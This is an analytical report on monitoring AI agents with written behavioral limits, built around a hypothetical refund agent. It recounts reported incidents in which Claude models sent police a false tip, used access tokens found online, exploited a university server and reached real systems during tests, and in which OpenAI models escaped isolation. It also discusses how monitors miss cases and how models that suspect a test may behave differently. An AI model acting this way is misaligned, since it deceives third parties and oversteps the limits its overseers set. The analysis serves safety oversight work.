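| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police an invented tip | Anthropic's actual list of banned actions | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens that it found online | Use only credentials issued to this agent | Yes |
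| Claude used link shorteners to get around a tool's limits | Fetch pages only from listed sites | Yes, but an agent that browses freely would have no such list |
| Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests | Make no connections outside the test network | Yes |
| OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment | Make no connections outside the test network | Yes, if the monitoring ran outside that environment |

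The police tip is especially informative because Anthropic had written down limits in advance. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions," according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the website gave no description of the perpetrator.

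An allowlist of actions would have stopped the tip only if it left out form submissions. But many ordinary website tasks involve submitting forms, so an agent practicing those tasks would probably have been allowed to do so. A rule against deceiving real people would cover the tip, but software can't detect a violation from the form alone. Restricting the agent to copies of websites would have worked, but it would have made the exercise less realistic.

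The third condition failed too. The model submitted the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28. The tip had been marked as spam, and investigators never received it.

An envelope would most clearly catch two cases in which Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens that Anthropic had not issued to it. In one, it found working tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map. In the other, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee. A checker that compared the credentials in each request with the agent's own would have flagged both cases if it could see the whole request. Ordinary webpages often use tokens in the background, so a careless version of this rule would also flag normal browsing.

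The university case is harder to catch. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a scientific tool on the university's server, so it exploited a flaw in another program there. The task needed that tool, so a list of permitted sites would probably have included the university. To catch the exploit, the checker would have had to recognize an improper command in a request to a permitted site.

These incidents can't be used to calculate a catch rate. Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). The table also leaves out any acts that nobody has discovered, which may be harder to detect than the known ones. Anthropic found that its new tools blocked every described case, but this provides only limited reassurance because its staff knew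 those cases when they ran the test. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that the tools are reliable.

### A simple rule that nobody enforced in time

The cybersecurity incidents involved a much simpler boundary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. No outside connections were expected, so a single one would have been enough to raise an alarm. Such a rule also produces few false alarms, because legitimate work never requires the forbidden action.

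*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. A 10% sample, for example, would have only a 10% chance of including any particular run. Anthropic didn't find one January incident until August. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set that contained the incident.

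Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or greater severity. An alarm on actual connections would have left far fewer cases to review, since a transcript can contain a web address even when the agent never connected to it.

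Anthropic now asks outside testers to specify the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries of each exercise. A monitor receives this scope in advance and ends the exercise if the model exceeds it. The scope is similar to a behavioral envelope but doesn't include expected frequencies. Anthropic also recommends phrasing a boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet," rather than a claim that the model has no access. In the four incidents, that claim was false, and Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to question whether the systems it encountered were real.

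OpenAI tightened its controls after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers safeguards during research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains models without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also halt a research job, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

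The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. At 400 refunds an hour, the shop's agent would issue about four more in those 35 seconds. The shop can tolerate that loss, but an agent can submit a false police tip in a moment. When nobody can undo an act, the checker has to block it before it happens. Anthropic's new classifier for evaluations blocks an attempt to escape the test environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

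People can still make the third condition fail. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. A shop manager could make the same mistake with warnings about an agent's actions.

### Monitoring OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI has published results from monitoring the coding agents that its own staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports these figures:

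| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Period | Five months |
| Volume | Tens of millions of coding runs |
| Moderate-severity alerts | About 1,000 conversations, many from deliberate internal tests |
| Highest-severity alerts | None from real conversations |

If each run counts as one conversation, the monitor raised a moderate alert in at most about one in 20,000. That is roughly seven alerts a day, few enough for people to read every one. OpenAI sent them to its safety oversight and security investigation teams.

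The highest level covers rare and serious misalignment, such as coherent scheming. No alerts at that level could mean that the agents never behaved this way or that the monitor missed it. As one check for misses, OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. How much this check shows depends on the number of reports. Flagging ten out of ten would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%, and flagging 100 out of 100 with a rate of up to about 3%. Employees also tend to report behavior they can see is wrong, so the check reveals little about subtler behavior.

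The monitor appears to have judged each conversation without an advance statement of what the agent should do or how often. The published account describes severity levels for all conversations but no such statement. This approach can identify harm that nobody thought to prohibit, but the monitor lacks facts that only the deployer knows, such as the refund agent's $200 limit, unless someone supplies them. It also worked after the fact, although OpenAI hopes that faster checks could eventually run before an action. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools.

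Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses (100 per million) and unauthorized data transfers in fewer than 0.0002% (2 per million), according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the company's safety report on the model. The shop's assumed rate of 10 misaligned calls per million is therefore plausible, but the published figures count only what the monitoring detected, and they measure responses rather than tool calls.

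### Whether behavior in tests predicts behavior in use

The same summary gives a much higher figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which took destructive actions in 18% to 25% of programming tests in which the testers had written the beginning of its response. The two sets of figures are compatible because they measure different behavior under different conditions. A test that puts the model in a bad situation shows what it may do there, while the rate in use also depends on how often that situation arises. A deployer needs an operational profile to estimate the rate in use from the test results.

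A good test result also does not show that a model is safe. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on real security incidents. The model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked simulated systems. Several publicly available Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree in these simulations, but Claude models had already entered real systems without authorization.

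A model's beliefs about its situation may explain part of the gap. Anthropic's preliminary view is that, in the cybersecurity incidents, Claude may have interpreted signs of a real internet connection as consistent with being in a simulation. If so, it acted recklessly toward real systems partly because it thought they were simulated.

A model might also behave better because it suspects a test, so it's risky to assume that a trial shows how an agent will behave with real customers. A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, though, and an ordinary trial with old customer emails might raise less suspicion than an alignment test.

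Suppose the refund agent mishandles 1% of requests when it suspects a test and 4% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of trial cases, the measured failure rate will be:

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 1.3%

If it suspects a test in only 10% of real cases, the actual rate will be:

0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 3.7%

The trial would suggest that the agent easily meets the shop's limit of 2.5%, when it doesn't. The shop couldn't solve this by looking only at the cases where the agent raised no suspicion. A trial with 300 refund requests would include just 30 of them. Even if the agent handled all 30 correctly, the failure rate for such cases could still be nearly 10%.

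A baseline learned from the trial would contain the same error, but the effect depends on the direction of the error. If the agent is more careful in tests, its ordinary behavior after launch will look unusual and raise alarms. These would be useful, but staff might dismiss them as false and adjust the baseline to match the new behavior. If the agent is less careful in tests because it thinks nothing in them is real, the baseline will include reckless behavior as normal, and the checker will miss that behavior after launch.

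The written parts of an envelope are less vulnerable because they don't depend on how the agent behaves in a trial. The $200 limit comes from the shop's policy, and the forecast of 60,000 refund requests comes from its customers. The expected number of refunds is safer if the shop bases it on past staff decisions. The shop can also compare the share of requests the agent refunds in the trial with the share it refunds in its first weeks of use. A large difference would be a reason to read the conversations, although a change in what customers ask for could also explain it.

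*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.) distinguishes three kinds of oversight: auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during operation and investigating incidents afterward. If models increasingly recognize audits, deployers will have to rely more on the other two. An envelope can help with both, because it gives the monitor a standard to check behavior against and investigators a record of what the deployer expected.

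### Obvious departures and harm by permitted means

The argument for envelopes is strongest for acts like the token requests and the outside connections. A deployer can write a rule against each one without knowing much about the model. Software can check the rules quickly, and an auditor can later apply the same rule to the same log and get the same answer, whereas a language model asked to judge the conversation again might not.

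Such rules also apply whatever the agent's reasons. An agent that uses someone else's token breaks the rule whether it was scheming, confused or just trying to finish the job. Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete the task as given. Working around a restriction often requires an account, connection or tool that the deployer never gave the agent, and a short list of permitted ones is enough to reveal its use.

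The opposing argument is that a useful agent needs permission to write emails, edit records or spend money, and each permission allows harmful uses as well as good ones. The false police tip, for example, was an ordinary form submission. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations with models from six developers to look for harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request, and agentic misalignment, in which a model acts on motivations of its own. An agent with permission to edit records could falsify them through either failure without making a forbidden call. The attacks that Sapien's rules allowed also mostly depended on what the content meant.

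This problem gets worse as the agent's job gets broader. The refund agent can do limited damage with its three tools, but an assistant that handles a company's correspondence could mislead customers, staff and suppliers using only permitted emails. The company might then give the assistant more access because it has a long record without violations, although that record shows only that it stayed within the rules.

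Both arguments are sound, and they concern different acts. The incidents give a deployer good reason to enforce boundaries that legitimate work never crosses, but no reason to treat compliance as evidence that an agent is aligned. The share of serious harm that agents cause by permitted means is unknown, because developers publish examples and selected rates rather than complete counts.

Reading a random sample of conversations helps find common problems but not rare ones. If ten of the shop's 200,000 monthly requests involve misaligned behavior, a reviewer who reads 1,000 conversations has about a 5% chance of seeing any of them.

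The shop can catch more misbehavior by recording more of what happens outside the conversation. If the warehouse scans every returned parcel, software can match refunds for returned items to parcels and flag any refund with no parcel after two weeks. Those refunds would then fall outside the bounds even if they looked normal in the agent's log. The check would come too late to prevent the first bad payment, but it could stop the agent from repeating the mistake for months.
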